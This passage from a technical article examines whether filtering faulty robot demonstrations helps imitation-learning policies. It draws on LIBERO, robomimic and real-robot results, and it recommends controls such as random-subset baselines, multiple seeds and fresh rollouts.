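| Trajectory alignment | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Consistency of actions | 0.280 | 77.8% |
| No filtering, 80 demonstrations | – | 3.3% |
| Perfect filtering, 16 demonstrations | – | 93.3% |

These success rates are hard to reconcile with the data. Only 16 demonstrations were clean, so even a filter that kept all of them also kept 44 faulty ones. At least 73% of every filtered dataset was therefore faulty, compared with 80% before filtering. It would be surprising if such a small change raised success from 3% to 90%.

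Consistency of actions had an AUROC of 0.280, so it usually ranked faulty demonstrations above clean ones. If its scores followed a bell curve, the filter would have kept about 8 of the 16 clean demonstrations, and 86% of the filtered dataset would have been faulty. Yet the policy trained on the filtered data succeeded 77.8% of the time, an improvement that removing faults can't explain.

Removing data at random might have worked just as well, but Bedi didn't test it. A policy that outputs a single averaged gripper command may switch from dropping the bowl to holding it after a small change in the data. In that case, almost any change to the dataset could sharply raise or lower the success rate.

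Some scorers also used information that engineers usually lack. The isolation forest, nearest-neighbor and alignment scorers compared each demonstration with ones known to be clean. An engineer with enough clean demonstrations could train on them directly. In the same study, a policy trained on 47 clean demonstrations succeeded 90% of the time.

A follow-up, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), used five training runs on each of three LIBERO tasks, again with 80% faulty data. On one task, filtering raised success from 11% to between 86% and 92%, so the large jump is repeatable there. On another, unfiltered policies already averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 38 points, and with some filters, success ranged from 0% to 100% across runs. This study had no random-removal comparison either.

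The follow-up mainly tested using a different scorer for each phase of a task, such as approaching or lifting. This never gave the best average result. Bedi's explanation is that the fault affected only the lift, so averaging the rankings from four phases gave the lift's ranking only a quarter of the weight. Variation between runs makes the comparison weak on two of the three tasks, but the same dilution could plausibly affect any score that averages many harmless steps with a few important ones.

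### Better than random removal, worse than keeping everything

A filter can correctly identify bad demonstrations and still make the policy worse by removing them, because training on them may be better than training without them. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, adding 40 demonstrations from robomimic's worse operators to 40 from the better ones improved a BC-RNN policy on Square as much as adding about 18 more from the better operators would have.

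The mixed dataset of 80 was therefore about as useful as 58 good demonstrations. A perfect filter would remove the 40 weaker demonstrations and leave 40 good ones. Removing half at random would leave a mixture of 40, about as useful as 29 good ones. Perfect filtering is much better than random removal, but worse than keeping all 80 demonstrations.

The study tested four such additions, each doubling a dataset of 12, 16, 32 or 40 good demonstrations. All four raised the success rate, whether the robot had 25, 40 or 100 seconds to finish.

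The same pattern appeared on real robots. In Hejna and colleagues' pen-in-cup task and Kulkarni and colleagues' pick-and-place task, filtering beat random removal but did not beat training on all the data.

Filtering can fail even when it removes exactly the faulty demonstrations. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) tested this with two motion-planning programs, one that produced smooth paths and one that produced jittery paths. A policy trained only on the smooth paths moved smoothly but performed poorly. Training on both kinds gave a success rate of at least 99%, apparently because the jittery paths covered more situations.

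The paper's own method keeps the jittery paths but trains on them only at high noise levels. A diffusion policy learns to remove both large and small amounts of noise, and large amounts hide the jitter and leave only the general route visible. The policy still succeeded at least 99% of the time and moved about twice as smoothly as one trained on all the data in the ordinary way.

### The same filter with two kinds of policy

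The robomimic results already suggested that the best filter depends on the policy, since removing the worse operators' Square data would have helped plain BC but hurt BC-RNN. Hejna et al. and Agia et al. got opposite results from filtering Square, but they also used different filters and inputs.

Bassi provides stronger evidence by training two kinds of policy on the same selections. The data came from robomimic's 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, of which 716 succeeded. Every recording has 150 steps, so a scorer can't use length to tell them apart. Bassi used each filter to select 1,950 demonstrations, then trained a diffusion policy and a Gaussian-mixture BC policy on each selection.

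| Training data | Mixture policy, 10 runs | Diffusion policy, 5 runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successes only (716) | 89.2% | 54.4% |
| No filtering (1,950) | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| Random half | 36.0% | 11.6% |
| Half with the lowest jerk | 33.2% | 21.2% |
| Half with the lowest TED | 24.0% | 9.2% |

Keeping the demonstrations with the least jerk made no clear difference to the mixture policy but nearly doubled the diffusion policy's success rate. Measured against random selection, the two effects differ by about 12 points, more than four times the standard error.

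TED came last with both policies, although its harm was statistically clear only for the mixture policy. It measures how far the gripper strays from a smoothed version of its path. In some failed attempts, the gripper hovered in one place while opening and closing, so it stayed close to the smoothed path. Successful attempts needed large movements to reach and grasp the can. TED therefore tended to rank failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.376. Bassi reimplemented TED from its published description, and the original program may behave somewhat differently.

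The reason for the jerk result is unclear. The diffusion policy did poorly even when Bassi trained it only on successes. Both policies output movements rather than target positions, which Chi and colleagues had found to work worse for diffusion policies. The benefit of low jerk may depend on this choice. The unfiltered dataset had only 1,950 demonstrations, so the experiment compares ways of choosing half the data and doesn't show whether training on all 3,900 would have worked better.

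Demonstrations selected using one policy can also improve another. Agia and colleagues argue that erratic movements and unreliable strategies are faults in the data itself, so removing them should help almost any policy. This would explain why demonstrations they selected with a small diffusion policy also improved π0. The choice of policy probably matters more for demonstrations that are flawed but useful, because policies differ in how much they benefit from the extra situations these demonstrations cover and how much the conflicting actions harm them.

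### A sound test of a filter

A sound test uses the policy, inputs and training settings that engineers intend to use on the robot. It also needs several controls:

1. Train on the full dataset and on random subsets as large as the filtered one. The full dataset shows whether filtering is worthwhile, and the random subsets show how much the loss of data costs by itself. One random subset may be unusually good or bad, so it is better to average several.
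2. Keep the number of training updates the same and report the number of recorded steps. Equal numbers of demonstrations can hold very different amounts of data, as with robomimic's better and worse operators.
3. Compare the filter with one that simply removes the longest recordings, and check its AUROC among recordings of similar length. Test the policies with a generous time limit as well as the usual one. Otherwise, a filter that removes slow demonstrations may appear to make the policy more capable when it only makes it faster.
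4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of the data. Drawing a new starting subset for each seed also shows how much the result depends on particular demonstrations.
5. Try several removal fractions, including zero. A filter may help when it removes the worst 10% and do harm when it removes half.
6. Compare the removed demonstrations with the kept ones. Engineers should check starting positions, routes, grips and recoveries, and measure success separately for rare starting positions. An average can hide the loss of a strategy, and a test under ordinary conditions can miss it altogether. In TuckBox, for instance, sliding the box stopped working only after its weight distribution changed.
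7. Use fresh rollouts for the final comparison, from starting positions that played no part in scoring, choosing the removal fraction or choosing a checkpoint.

Three seeds are rarely enough to show whether filtering helps. In Bassi's experiment, success rates for the mixture policy typically varied by about 6 points between runs. At that level of variation, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 5 points with three seeds per dataset and 2.7 with ten. Detecting a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time would take about 23 seeds per dataset.

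Bassi's results changed with more seeds. With five seeds, the mixture policy seemed to perform worse with every filter than with either unfiltered dataset. With ten, only TED's harm remained clear after correction for the number of comparisons. The results also depended on the choice of checkpoint. Compared with no filtering, TED's harm to the diffusion policy was statistically clear when Bassi averaged all eight checkpoints, but not when Bassi used each run's best one.

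The policy trained with the best-scoring removal fraction needs fresh rollouts because its score is likely to be partly luck, as with the best-scoring checkpoint. Suppose filtering has no effect, so the unfiltered policy and the policies trained with five different removal fractions all have a true success rate of 50%. If engineers test each filtered policy with 50 rollouts, the best will score about 58% on average. Comparing that score with a single test of the unfiltered policy will make filtering seem to add about 8 points on average.

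### Choosing how much to remove

A rough estimate of the share of bad demonstrations helps narrow the range. One way to get it is to watch a random sample of the recordings. If a share b of the data is bad and the filter keeps a share k, then at least

1 − (1 − b)/k

of the kept data is bad whenever this number is positive. In the LIBERO audit, b was 0.8 and k was 0.75, which gives 73%. To leave a dataset that was at least half clean, a perfect filter would have had to keep no more than 32 of the 80 demonstrations.

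A filter that removes too much data also discards good demonstrations. If only 10% of the demonstrations are bad and a filter removes half of the dataset, it discards at least 44% of the good ones. Whether that loss matters depends on how many similar demonstrations remain, so removing a fraction that works for a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations may not work for one of 50.

If keeping either of two fractions of the data leads to about the same success rate, the larger fraction is safer because the extra demonstrations may cover situations that the test rollouts didn't include. The smaller fraction is better when the goal is to save computation, or when inspection shows that the extra demonstrations contain a dangerous action.

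A full test on a real robot can require 5,000 rollouts: five fractions, a filtered and a random subset at each fraction, five seeds per subset, and 100 rollouts per policy. At 25 seconds each, the rollouts take about 35 hours, not counting scene resets. Engineers with less time can test one or two fractions, but they still need the full dataset and a random subset for comparison.
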